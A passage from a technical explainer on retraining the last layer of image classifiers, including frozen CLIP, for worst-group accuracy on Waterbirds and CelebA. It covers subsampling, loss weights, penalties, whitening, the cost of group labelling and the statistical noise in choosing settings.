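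A frozen CLIP encoder should avoid this problem. Its web training data may include some of the task's photographs, but it is about as likely to include test images as fitting images. The better source for the balanced set is therefore the split with more images of the smallest group, which is the training set for CelebA and the validation set for Waterbirds. One can also combine the two splits if both have group labels.

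### Subsampling, oversampling and loss weights

Subsampling discards most of the images from the large groups. Oversampling and loss weighting keep them. Oversampling picks a group at random and then an image from that group, so images from rare groups are repeated often. Loss weighting uses each image once but multiplies its loss by a weight, usually inversely proportional to the size of its group. On average, both methods give each group the same influence on the head.

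Kirichenko and colleagues compared subsampling with oversampling on ResNet-50 encoders trained on each task. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Images for the new head | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Oversampling | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| Training | Subsampling | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Validation | Oversampling | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| Validation | Subsampling | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Subsampling did better than oversampling in every row, by more than 20 points on CelebA. The difference is smallest for the Waterbirds validation set, whose groups are much closer in size. The CelebA validation set has 8,535 dark-haired women and only 182 blond men, so oversampling uses each blond man about 47 times as often as each dark-haired woman. With 2,048 numbers per embedding, the head may be able to memorise those 182 men by accidental details that don't help with new ones.

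However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of oversampling, because the two kinds of heads were also fitted differently. The oversampled heads came from ten passes of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of images. The subsampled heads were averages of ten fits with a tuned l1 penalty.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, got much better results from oversampling. They drew group-balanced batches from half of the validation set and used a fixed l2 penalty. Worst-group accuracy was 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA, close to the results for subsampling, so something other than oversampling in the fitting probably caused much of the 20-point gap.

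Loss weights have a further problem when the embedding has many dimensions. If the head can correctly classify every image it is fitted on, it can bring all the losses close to zero whatever the weights. The weights then have little effect on the final head, unless a penalty or early stopping limits the fit. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the less extreme case where there are more images than dimensions, but not many more, and found that the usual weights are too small.

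Their analysis covers two classes of unequal size, not four groups. Let π₊ be the rare class's share of the images, π₋ the common class's share, and δ the number of dimensions divided by the number of images. For a squared-error loss and classes that form two round Gaussian clouds, the two classes have equal error when the weight on the rare class is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

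The first term is the conventional weight, the ratio of the class sizes. The second term is zero if the classes are equally common and approaches zero as the number of images grows.

ViT-L/14 embeddings have 768 dimensions. With 3,840 images, 768 of them from the rare class, π₊ and δ are both 0.2. The conventional weight is 4, but the formula gives 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. The weight is larger because the head partly memorises heavily weighted images, which shrinks its remaining errors on them, and small errors have little influence on the head. In this example, a weight of 7 has about the influence that a weight of 4 would have without memorisation.

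The formula works only if δ is less than 2π₊, meaning that there are fewer dimensions than examples in the balanced set that subsampling would produce. Otherwise, no weight makes the two errors equal, and the rare class always has the higher error.

Stromberg and colleagues describe the corrected weight as much better than the conventional one in a simulation with these proportions. Solving their equations for that case gives a smaller advantage, with a worst-class error of about 5.5% for the corrected weight of 7 and 5.6% for the conventional weight of 4. Subsampling gives 9.1% because it discards 2,304 of the 3,840 images, so in this setting keeping all the data matters much more than the exact weight.

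Different conditions may explain the apparent contradiction with the table above. CelebA's validation set would give a balanced set of only 728 images, far fewer than the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50 embedding. If the same condition roughly holds for four groups, we can't expect weighting to equalise the errors there. Weighting has a better chance with ViT-L/14 embeddings of the CelebA training set, which would give a balanced set of 5,548 images for only 768 dimensions. The Waterbirds training set would give a balanced set of 224 images, which is again too few.

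Stromberg and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an image network to recognise straight hair, which 21% of the people in CelebA have. The best weight on the rare class increased when they used fewer images, as the formula implies. But this is not strong evidence about group weights on CLIP, because they tuned class weights on one problem.

Subsampling is a sensible starting point because it has no weights to choose. If the smallest group is large compared with the number of dimensions, a weighted head is also worth fitting. One can then choose the weight in the same way as the penalty strength, by worst-group accuracy on the second half of the fitting images.

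### Averaging several heads

Repeating the random draw recovers some of the data that subsampling discards. All ten balanced sets from Waterbirds contain the same 266 waterbirds, but the landbirds change each time, and together the ten sets include about 96% of the landbirds available. On CelebA, ten draws from the validation set can use at most 1,820 of the 8,535 dark-haired women.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a single head had a worst-group accuracy of 85% on CelebA, and an average of three heads reached 88.6%. Averaging more than three made little further difference. Fitting a head to a few hundred stored embeddings takes so little computing that there is no reason to limit the number of draws.

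Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the heads' scores, because the scores are linear, so the final classifier is still a single linear head. If each draw has its own scaling of the features, the weights and constants need to be converted back to the original features before they are averaged. Suppose a draw subtracts the mean *m*ⱼ from feature *j* and divides by the standard deviation *s*ⱼ, and the fit then gives a weight *v*ⱼ and a constant *c*. The converted weight is *v*ⱼ/*s*ⱼ, and the converted constant is *c* minus the sum of *v*ⱼ*m*ⱼ/*s*ⱼ over all features.

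### Preparing CLIP's embeddings

CLIP's image encoder ends with a projection layer, a matrix that maps the encoder's internal features into the space shared by images and text. In ViT-L/14, this layer turns 1,024 numbers into 768. One can fit the head on the features from before or after this layer.

Any head applied after the projection has an equivalent before it. If *P* is the projection matrix and *h* the internal features, then *w* · (*Ph*) equals (*P*ᵀ*w*) · *h*, so the weights *P*ᵀ*w* give the same scores. But some heads that use the internal features have no equivalent after the projection, because projecting 1,024 numbers down to 768 removes some directions. The projection was trained to help match images with captions, so the lost directions may include details that captions seldom mention.

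However, the extra 256 dimensions of the internal features make it easier for the head to overfit a small balanced set. The projected features can also be compared directly with the zero-shot head, whose text embeddings exist only in the shared space. The projected features are the more natural default for subjects that captions describe well, and the internal features are worth trying when the core feature is unusual. A single run of the encoder produces both, so one can compare them on the second half of the fitting images.

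The next choice is whether to scale each embedding to length 1. CLIP's training compares images and text by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so that training gives the length no useful meaning. Scaling the embeddings prevents the head from relying on length and gives it the same inputs as the zero-shot classifier.

Scaling the features also changes how strongly the l2 penalty acts. In a vector of length 1 with 768 entries, a typical entry has a size of about 0.036. The weights must then be about 28 times as large to produce the same score as with features of size 1, which makes the l2 penalty 768 times as large. A penalty strength taken from a paper that used a different scaling would therefore have a different effect here.

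Kirichenko and colleagues standardised every feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the images used to fit the head. For l1 they tried seven strengths, with values of *C* from 0.01 to 1, where *C* is the setting in the scikit-learn software library that equals 1/(*n*λ). With 532 unit-length embeddings and no standardisation, a *C* of 0.01 would set practically every weight to zero. Anyone who uses their range should standardise after scaling to unit length, or search much larger values of *C* instead.

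### Choosing the penalty

Kirichenko and colleagues used an l1 penalty to make the head drop unneeded features, because their balanced sets were small compared with the embeddings (about 500 images and 2,048 features on Waterbirds). Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. The penalty therefore helped, but a well-tuned l2 penalty might have worked as well.

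LaBonte and colleagues found little difference between l1 and l2 penalties, and used a fixed l2 penalty to avoid tuning it. Their version of DFR scored 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA, compared with the 91.1% and 89.4% they quote for the original implementation. The two versions differ in several other ways, so we can't attribute either difference in score to the penalty.

They suggest that the similarity arises because l1 doesn't produce sparse weights under the gradient-based training they used. Small gradient steps shrink a weight but seldom make it exactly zero. The solvers in standard logistic regression software do produce zeros, so their comparison provides little evidence about an l1 penalty fitted with such a solver.

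The case for l1 may also be weaker for CLIP. Sparse weights make sense if individual numbers in the embedding have their own meanings, such as one that responds to beaks and another to waves. But CLIP's training depends only on the angles between projected embeddings. Rotating all the image and text embeddings together would change every number without changing any cosine similarity, so there is less reason to expect a single number to stand for a single feature, although the details of training might still favour some directions. Rotation doesn't affect an l2 penalty. Le and colleagues' results on skin images also suggested a drawback of sparse heads, which keep few features that could cancel out a mixed one.

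The choice of penalty also depends on the amount of data. In a separate experiment on removing background cues from ImageNet classifiers, Kirichenko and colleagues had up to 45,000 images for the new head. They switched to l2 with an untuned strength because the images far outnumbered the features. For a balanced set of a few hundred CLIP embeddings, trying both penalties over a wide range of strengths makes more sense.

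Small differences in validation accuracy should not decide the penalty strength. On Waterbirds, the second half of the validation set has about 66 waterbirds on each background, so one more correct answer in either group raises that group's accuracy by 1.5 points. At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 3.7 points. Several penalty strengths will usually be within that margin of the best, and a stronger one is the more cautious choice because it leaves less room for overfitting.

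Because *C* equals 1/(*n*λ), refitting on all the images with the same *C* halves λ if *n* doubles. This is usually harmless, since a larger set generally needs a weaker penalty, but keeping λ the same requires recalculating *C* for the larger set.

### Whitening the embeddings

An l2 penalty applies equally to all weights, so it favors features that vary more, which need smaller weights to change the score by the same amount. Suppose the background feature varies by about 5 units from image to image and the bird feature by about 1. Changing the score by 2 takes a weight of 0.4 on the background or 2 on the bird. The squares of these weights are 0.16 and 4, so the penalty for using the bird is 25 times as large.

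Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the same thing happens with any embedding. Its variation can be divided into perpendicular directions, the principal components, each with its own variance *V*ₖ. Let *a*ₖ be the typical size of direction *k*'s contribution to the score, which is its weight multiplied by the square root of *V*ₖ. The sum of squared weights is then

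$$\sum_k w_k^2 = \sum_k \frac{a_k^2}{V_k}$$

A contribution of a given size therefore incurs a smaller l2 penalty in a direction with high variance. If the background causes the largest differences between images, the penalty biases the head towards using it. The same bias exists without an explicit penalty if the head can perfectly separate the images it is fitted on, because gradient descent then tends towards the separating head with the smallest weights for a given margin.

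Whitening removes this preference. It centres the embeddings, rotates them so that the principal components become the new features, and divides each feature by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1, so directions that contribute equally to the score incur the same weight penalty. Whitening requires no group or class labels.

Standardising the original features is not enough, because they can still be correlated. For example, if two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance is 1.9 along the direction where they rise and fall together, but only 0.1 along the direction where one rises as the other falls. A background that affects many features at once would still create a high-variance direction, which the head could exploit using only small weights.

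Holstege and colleagues first tested whitening on 1,000 artificial training examples. A spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of them and had five times the scale of the core feature, and many other features were pure noise. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label only half the time. An ordinary head relied heavily on the spurious feature and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and still did much better than the ordinary head when there were more.

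They then fitted l2-penalised heads on a ResNet-50 trained on each task, weighting the loss by class but not by group. On Waterbirds, whitening the embeddings raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with leaving them untreated, and by 23.6 points compared with standardising them. Standardising therefore made this head about 10 points worse than no treatment, even though it is part of the original DFR procedure. Whitening also produced a significant gain on CelebA.

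Whitening helped less consistently with DFR, which already makes the background much less useful for predicting the label. With an l2 version of DFR, whitening improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA. The Waterbirds gain may also depend on how little data the heads were trained on. Holstege and colleagues used a version of the dataset whose validation set has the same skew as the training set, with only 13 images in the smallest group. Each balanced set therefore had 52 images, compared with 532 in the usual version. With so few images, chance patterns are common, and a penalty that favours the background would do more damage.

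Whitening can also amplify noise, because it enlarges the directions with the smallest variances, and some of these are almost pure noise when the number of images is close to the number of dimensions. In the artificial data, simple whitening performed poorly when the two numbers were equal. Holstege and colleagues reduced the problem with a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the measured variances to allow for sampling error. On the real image datasets, simple whitening and the shrinkage version did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

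CLIP users could easily run into this problem. A balanced set from the CelebA validation data has 728 images, fewer than the 768 dimensions of a ViT-L/14 embedding. Whitening needs no labels, so one could estimate the variances from all the stored embeddings of the task's images instead of from the balanced set alone. Holstege and colleagues did not test this, because they estimated the variances separately on each balanced set for DFR.

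The method assumes that the spurious feature has higher variance than the core feature. If the core feature has the higher variance, whitening removes a difference that was helping the head. On a text dataset where negation words are the spurious cue, whitening did not significantly change the worst-group accuracy of the ordinary head.

Besides ResNet-50, Holstege and colleagues tested a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. They found similar results for ordinary heads, except that standardising worked about as well as whitening on CelebA. They fine-tuned both image encoders on each task, so the effect of whitening on frozen CLIP embeddings has yet to be shown. One reason to think whitening could help is that CLIP's Waterbirds embeddings separated mainly by background in plots by You and colleagues.

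## How many group-labelled examples are needed

The steps in the previous section assume that the images already have group labels. On a new task, someone has to label them, and the number of labels needed depends on their use. Some labelled images go into the balanced set used to fit the head. Others are used to measure the accuracy of each candidate head in order to choose the penalty. Both uses require examples of the rare group, and finding them usually means labelling many more images than either use needs.

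On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted each final head to 728 images, 182 from each group. They chose the penalty using half of the validation set, and that half contains about 91 blond men. To identify the blond men, they used labels for all 19,867 validation images, far more than the 728 used for fitting.

### The cost of finding the rare group

If a group makes up a share *p* of the images, finding *k* examples takes about *k*/*p* labels on average. Blond men make up 0.92% of CelebA's validation images, so labelling at random costs about 109 labels for each one. Knowing one of the two attributes in advance reduces the cost:

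| Already known | Images to search | Labels per blond man |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attribute | 19,867 | 109 |
| Gender | 8,458 men | 46 |
| Hair colour | 3,056 blond people | 17 |

The last row is the usual situation, because hair colour is the class and a classification task normally comes with class labels. Labelling the gender of all 3,056 blond people to find the men also yields more than enough blond women. The two dark-haired groups are about equally common, so roughly 370 more gender labels would give 182 images of each. The total is about 3,430 labels instead of 19,867. At an assumed five seconds per image, labelling would take a little under five hours instead of nearly 28.

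Finding fewer blond men takes proportionally fewer gender labels. Finding 50 takes about 840 labels on average, though the number could easily be 100 or so higher or lower by chance.

Labelling errors do the most damage in the rare group. Suppose an annotator gets gender wrong in 1% of the blond images. About 29 of the 2,874 blond women are then labelled as men, alongside about 180 correctly labelled blond men, so 14% of the images labelled as blond men show women. Checking every image with the rare label a second time would remove most of these errors and take only about 210 more labels.

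Finding images of the rare groups takes fewer labels in the usual Waterbirds validation set than it would in practice. Half of the waterbirds in that set are on land, so someone who already knows the type of bird needs only two background labels, on average, to find each waterbird on land. In the training set, which has the skew that makes the problem hard, it takes about 20 labels to find each waterbird on land or landbird on water. Collecting 133 images of each rare group from new data with that skew would take about 5,300 background labels, whereas the whole validation set has only 1,199 images.

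### Two versions of Waterbirds

The version of Waterbirds that Holstege and colleagues used to test whitening has a much more skewed validation set than the usual one. The table compares its group sizes with those that LaBonte and colleagues list for the usual version:

| Validation group | LaBonte and colleagues | Holstege and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 467 | 898 |
| Landbirds on water | 466 | 47 |
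| Waterbirds on land | 133 | 13 |
| Waterbirds on water | 133 | 241 |
| Largest balanced set | 532 | 52 |

Both validation sets have 1,199 images. In both versions, the training and validation sets together contain 4,615 landbirds and 1,379 waterbirds, so the versions probably use the same birds, divided differently. The main difference is the backgrounds, which match the type of bird in 95% of the skewed version's validation images.

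Kirichenko and colleagues report retraining the last layer on about 500 Waterbirds examples, which fits the version with 532 examples and rules out the one with 52. It is unclear which version was used for the CLIP scores reported by Zhu and colleagues and by You and colleagues.

The version affects how reliably one can choose the penalty, as well as the size of the balanced set. If one uses half of the skewed validation set to choose it, that half contains only six or seven waterbirds on land, so a single bird changes the accuracy on that group by about 15 points.

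The group balance of the validation set also affects methods that add validation images to the training data. LaBonte and colleagues trained ordinary ERM networks with and without half of the validation set. On Waterbirds, the 600 extra images raised worst-group accuracy from 72.4% to 81.6%, without any group labels. On CelebA, about 9,900 extra images raised it only from 44.1% to 44.5%. The Waterbirds images helped because their backgrounds were already balanced within each type of bird, while the CelebA images had the same skew as the training data. The gain on Waterbirds would probably be much smaller if its validation set were skewed too.

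It is therefore worth counting the images in each of the four validation groups in one's copy of Waterbirds before comparing a score with a published one. If the smallest group has 13 images instead of 133, the scores come from quite different problems. LaBonte and colleagues also note that some bird labels are wrong, and that they used the uncorrected labels to match earlier work.

### Accuracy at different set sizes

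The most useful evidence would be a learning curve, which plots worst-group accuracy against the number of images per group in a balanced set. The DFR ablations of Kirichenko and colleagues varied the encoder's training, the penalty, the number of random draws and the number of retrained layers, but not the size of the balanced set. However, combining their main results with two experiments by LaBonte and colleagues gives three sizes for Waterbirds and two for CelebA:

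| Dataset | Images per group | Images in one balanced set | Worst-group accuracy | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 33 | about 130 | 90.4% | LaBonte and colleagues, varying the rare group |
| Waterbirds | about 66 | about 265 | 91.6% | LaBonte and colleagues, balanced subset |
| Waterbirds | 133 | 532 | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| CelebA | 92 | 368 | 88.7% | LaBonte and colleagues, varying the rare group |
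| CelebA | about 91 | about 365 | 88.1% | LaBonte and colleagues, balanced subset |
| CelebA | 182 | 728 | 88.3% | Kirichenko and colleagues |

The Waterbirds sizes for LaBonte and colleagues are calculated from their description of how they built each set. All the encoders were ResNet-50 networks trained on the task.

Using four times as many images was associated with a gain of 2.5 points on Waterbirds, while using twice as many made no visible difference on CelebA. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so the gap between 88.1% and 88.7% amounts to about one person. These comparisons are loose because Kirichenko and colleagues also tuned the penalty and averaged ten heads. But they suggest that most of the benefit comes with the first few dozen images per group when the encoder has been trained on the task.

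Adding images from the large groups does not seem to help much either. LaBonte and colleagues compared a balanced subset with group-balanced batches drawn from all of the held-out half of the validation set. On CelebA, the subset of about 365 images gave 88.1%, and balanced batches from all 9,934 images gave 87.0%. On Waterbirds, the figures were 91.6% and 92.4%. Both approaches used the same rare images, so the size of the rare group probably matters more than the total. One exception is that averaging several random draws improves results, although on CelebA the extra draws add new images from the large groups but no new blond men.

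A few hundred images are enough only because the encoder has already learned the features. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different parts of the network from scratch on balanced validation data:

| Retrained part | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

These are worst-group accuracies. They fall as the amount to be learned from the same few hundred images grows.

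### Too few examples of the rare group

LaBonte and colleagues also tested what happens when the rare group is smaller than the others. They started with balanced sets of 92 images per group on CelebA and, by their rule, about 33 per group on Waterbirds. They then replaced some images from the rare group with images of the same class from the common group. For example, one CelebA set had 23 blond men and 161 blond women, with the two dark-haired groups still at 92 each. On Waterbirds, they reduced both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

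| Rare images kept | Blond men | CelebA | Images in each rare Waterbirds group | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | about 12 | 72.0% | about 4 | 63.1% |
| 25% | 23 | 78.2% | about 8 | 73.6% |
| 50% | 46 | 83.7% | about 17 | 83.2% |
| 75% | 69 | 87.0% | about 25 | 86.5% |
| 100% | 92 | 88.7% | about 33 | 90.4% |

The first rare images help the most. On CelebA, going from 12 to 46 blond men added almost 12 points, and going from 46 to 92 added five. LaBonte and colleagues write that, averaged over these two datasets and two text datasets, the first 25% of the rare examples give 67% of the total improvement over ERM. In their table, the average is 56% at that point and 67% at 37.5%. Returns still diminish, but the early rise is less steep than they say.

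Retraining on too few rare images can also lower worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, retraining with about four images in each rare group lowered the ERM network's worst-group accuracy from 72.4% to 63.1%, and retraining with about eight only matched the original. On CelebA, retraining with just two or three images of blond men raised worst-group accuracy from 44.1% to 61.1%, because the retraining set also had equal numbers of blond and dark-haired people.

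This table doesn't show how the score changes with the size of a balanced set, because gender also becomes a better predictor of hair colour in the head's training data as the number of blond men falls. In the set with 23 blond men and 161 blond women, 64% of the women are blond but only 20% of the men are. A balanced set of 23 images per group would remove this correlation but have only a quarter as many images, so it is unclear whether a head trained on it would score above or below 78.2%.

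In another experiment, LaBonte and colleagues reduced the fraction of group-labelled images available to DFR and compared it with their own method, which fits the head without group labels and uses them only to choose its settings. DFR lost more accuracy than this method when group labels were very scarce. At 1% of the held-out data, CelebA had 99 labelled images and Waterbirds had six. A random sample of 99 CelebA images contains about one blond man on average, and has a 40% chance of containing none. With so few labels, DFR's weakness may come mainly from choosing the images at random. Labelling 99 images of blond people instead would yield about six blond men.

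### An experiment with new backgrounds

Some datasets let researchers create balanced images instead of searching for them. Kirichenko and colleagues used ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and has a version with each object on a random background. They fitted new heads on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and plotted accuracy against the number of these random-background images, up to 45,000.

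A head fitted to the original images had 92% accuracy on objects against black and 86% on objects with random backgrounds. Retraining on mixed images improved accuracy on both, and on objects pasted onto paintings. Retraining on equal numbers of mixed and original images left accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged.

Other tests also showed that the retrained heads used the background less. On mixed images, 14.8% of the original head's answers matched the background's class instead of the object's, as did 11.2% of the answers from the head retrained on mixed images. Changing the background left 92.4% of the retrained head's answers the same, compared with 87.5% for the original head.

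Retraining gave only a small improvement on ImageNet-R, even with all 45,000 images. ImageNet-R contains artistic renderings of ImageNet objects, where unusual backgrounds are not the main difficulty. The experiment is also little help in estimating the effort of group labelling, since creating mixed images requires an outline of each object. It does show that anyone with outlines can make as many examples of a rare combination as they like, though the head may learn to recognise the pasting, as described earlier.

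### Measuring the curve for CLIP

None of these experiments used CLIP. Zhu and colleagues report each of their CLIP results at only one set size, which they do not state. Radford and colleagues found that, on average across their datasets, a linear classifier needed about four labelled images per class to match zero-shot CLIP. But they measured average accuracy and did not balance the images across groups.

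Retraining the last layer could require more images with a frozen CLIP encoder than with a network trained on the task. Training on the task tends to make the core feature prominent in the embedding, because the original head relies on it. In CLIP's embedding, the same feature may be one of many small differences between images, and the head then needs more examples to distinguish it from chance patterns. However, a ViT-L/14 embedding has 768 dimensions, fewer than half of the 2,048 in the ResNet-50 networks above, so chance patterns can arise in fewer directions.

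It is easy to measure the curve on one's own task once the embeddings are stored:

1. Set aside group-labelled images for measuring accuracy, separate from the final test set.
2. Draw balanced sets with 10, 20, 40 and 80 images per group from the remaining images, and repeat each draw several times.
3. Choose the penalty separately for each size, since smaller sets usually need a stronger one.
4. Compare the average worst-group accuracy at each size on the same held-out images.

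If accuracy is still clearly rising between 40 and 80 images, finding more images of the rare group will probably help. If it levels off well below the accuracy the task requires, trying a different encoder or fitting method may be a better use of time than labelling more images.

### Why a few hundred embeddings can be separated perfectly

A linear head can fit a small set perfectly, even with shuffled labels, as an example in two dimensions shows. A straight line can separate any three points that don't lie on one line, however they are labelled. This can fail with four points. If they are the corners of a square, no line can separate the two corners on one diagonal from the two on the other. A line works for the other 14 of the 16 ways to label the corners with two labels.

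In general, a head with *d* weights and a constant can fit any labelling of up to *d* + 1 images, as long as the embeddings have no exact linear relationship. Finding the head then means solving one equation per image, and there are at least as many unknowns as equations. For *n* images, a standard counting argument gives the fraction of all possible labellings that a linear head can fit:

$$F(n,d)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

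This is the probability of getting at most *d* heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For four points in two dimensions it is 7/8, which agrees with the 14 out of 16 above.

A ViT-L/14 embedding has 768 numbers, so a head can fit every possible labelling of the 532 Waterbirds images or the 728 CelebA images. At 1,400 images, it can still fit more than 99.9% of possible labellings. The share falls to half at 1,538 images and is below 0.01% at 1,700. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers, the share falls to half at 2,050 images. Real labels are related to the features, which makes them easier to fit than random ones, so a head may perfectly separate even larger sets of real images.

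Perfect accuracy on the balanced set is therefore almost no evidence that the head has learned the core feature. When a head can fit the set perfectly, the weights also depend largely on the penalty. If a head gives every image a score of at least 1 on the correct side, the logistic loss is at most 0.313 per image. Doubling the weights and the constant lowers this limit to 0.127, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to about 0.00005, without changing any of the predictions. Without a penalty, scaling them up further always lowers the loss, so the result depends on when the software stops.

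Even a very small l2 penalty settles which head is best. Holstege and colleagues point out that, as the penalty approaches zero, the direction of the weights approaches that of the max-margin classifier. For centred data and labels *y*ᵢ of 1 or −1, this is the solution of

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\, w\cdot x_i \geq 1 \text{ for every image } i$$

The conditions apply to every image, including any with a wrong label or a detail that matches its class only by chance. A stronger penalty lets the head misclassify such an image when fitting it would take large weights. This may partly explain why the DFR heads of Kirichenko and colleagues did worse without a penalty.

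The last layer can still overfit when the groups are balanced. In a balanced set, water is equally common behind both types of bird, but lakes or oceans may be more common behind one of them. In a set of *n* images, a detail unrelated to the label typically has a chance correlation with it of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.04 for 532 images and 0.14 for 52. With hundreds of features, the last layer can combine many of these small correlations to fit the training labels perfectly. Smaller balanced sets therefore usually need a stronger regularization penalty.

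### Noise in choosing the penalty

Since nearly every head fits the balanced set perfectly, one has to choose the penalty on other images. The precision of that choice depends on how many of them belong to the rare group. If a head's true accuracy on a group is *p* and one measures it on *n* images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 88% accuracy with 91 blond men, this is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 91), or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 6.7 points in each direction, so a measured 88% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 81% to 95%. The standard error falls slowly as the group grows:

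| Images in the group | Standard error at 88% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 13 | 9.0 points |
| 50 | 4.6 points |
| 91 | 3.4 points |
| 182 | 2.4 points |
| 400 | 1.6 points |
| 1,056 | 1.0 point |

Because of this noise, the penalty that gives the highest measured accuracy may not be the best one. That accuracy is also probably too high, because choosing the highest score favours heads whose scores were raised by noise. If seven heads were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of the seven scores would on average be 4.6 points too high, with 91 images in the rare group. In practice the heads are similar and are tested on the same images, so the effect is smaller. But the accuracy used to select the head should not be its reported accuracy.

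When two heads classify the same images, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the images that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose there are six such images among the 91 of blond men, and one head is right on four and the other on two. The first head scores 2.2 points higher, but two equally good heads would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in three. They would produce a split of at least five to one more than a fifth of the time. Only a split of six to zero, a difference of 6.6 points, would be fairly convincing evidence that one head is better.

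Five-fold cross-validation makes better use of the same labels than splitting the images into two halves. It divides the images into five parts, fits the head on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing once. With CelebA's 182 blond men, each fit can use about 146 images per group instead of 91. The combined test results cover all 182 men, which reduces the standard error from 3.4 to about 2.4 points. This requires five times as many fits, but fitting the head on stored embeddings takes little computing.

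Another option, which needs no selection images, is to fix the penalty in advance, as LaBonte and colleagues did. But they took their settings from earlier work on the same benchmarks, where others had already used group labels for tuning. Their good results are therefore weak evidence that a fixed penalty would work on a new task.

### A rule of thumb

For a new task, about 200 images of the rarest group is a reasonable target, not counting the final test set. With four groups, this gives a balanced set of 800 images. In five-fold cross-validation, each head trains on about 160 images per group, and if accuracy on the rare group is 88%, its standard error is 2.3 points. If the rare group makes up 5% of its class, finding 200 examples means labelling the spurious attribute in about 4,000 images from that class. At 1%, it means labelling 20,000, and methods that need fewer group labels become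 much more attractive.

With about 100 rare images, the standard error rises to 3.2 points, which is still small enough to rule out a badly chosen penalty. With about 30, it is roughly six points, so if many penalty strengths are compared, which one scores best is mostly luck. It then makes more sense to compare two or three widely spaced strengths and choose the strongest one that does about as well as the best. The Waterbirds results suggest that with fewer than ten rare images, the new head could be worse than the old one.

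The labelling costs and standard errors in this rule are calculations and apply to any encoder. The evidence that 30 to 180 images per group can be enough to fit a head comes from ResNet-50 networks trained on Waterbirds and CelebA. Using this range for frozen CLIP is an extrapolation, so it is best to collect the rare images in batches and check the learning curve after each batch.

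## Getting by with fewer or no group labels

Several methods fit a new last layer without group labels, but most still use these labels to choose settings such as the penalty or the number of training steps. The table lists the main options, starting with those that need the fewest labels.

| Method | Class labels | Group labels to fit the head | Group labels to choose settings |
|---|---|---|---|
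| Retraining on text | None | None, but the user has to name the spurious attribute | Optional |
| Class-balanced retraining | All images used | None | None |
| Selection by disagreement (SELF) | Training images and 20 to 500 held-out images | None | Yes |
| Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) | Training images | None | Yes |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA) | Training images | None | Yes |
| DFR | Held-out images | Yes | Yes |

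The last column can leave out most of the group labels a method uses. On CelebA, Zhu and colleagues chose among versions of PPA by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels for its 19,867 images. DFR needs no more group labels than that, because it can use the same images to fit its head and choose its penalty. A results table may therefore list one method as using group labels and another as using none, even though both needed the same number.

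### Class-balanced retraining

The simplest replacement for a group-balanced set is one with equal numbers of images from each class. LaBonte and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 networks trained on each task, and on two text datasets with BERT, a language model. They fixed all the settings in advance, so they used no group labels at all. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Balance of the held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA | Online comments | Sentence pairs |
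|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| By class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| By group | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The Waterbirds result is less impressive than it looks, because the validation images for each type of bird are split equally between land and water backgrounds. Balancing the classes therefore also balances the groups, and the 92.6% and 92.4% come from nearly the same procedure.

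CelebA is a fairer test of class balancing because gender still predicts hair colour after the classes are balanced. Balancing raises the share of blond men in the held-out data from 0.9% to 3.0%, but 65% of the women and only 11% of the men in the balanced set are blond. A head trained on this set can still improve its accuracy by using gender, which probably explains why it scored 13 points below the head trained on group-balanced data. The classes in the sentence-pair dataset were already equal in size, so balancing them changed nothing.

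LaBonte and colleagues then tested what can be done with only a skewed training set. They trained one network on the whole set with class-balanced batches. They trained another on 95% of it, then retrained the last layer on class-balanced batches from the remaining 5%. Holding data back raised worst-group accuracy from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on the online comments. Accuracy barely changed on Waterbirds (72.6% and 72.4%) and fell from 67.4% to 64.4% on the sentence pairs. They called the gains a "free lunch" but could not explain them, because the 5% was as skewed as the rest.

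### Why held-out data helps

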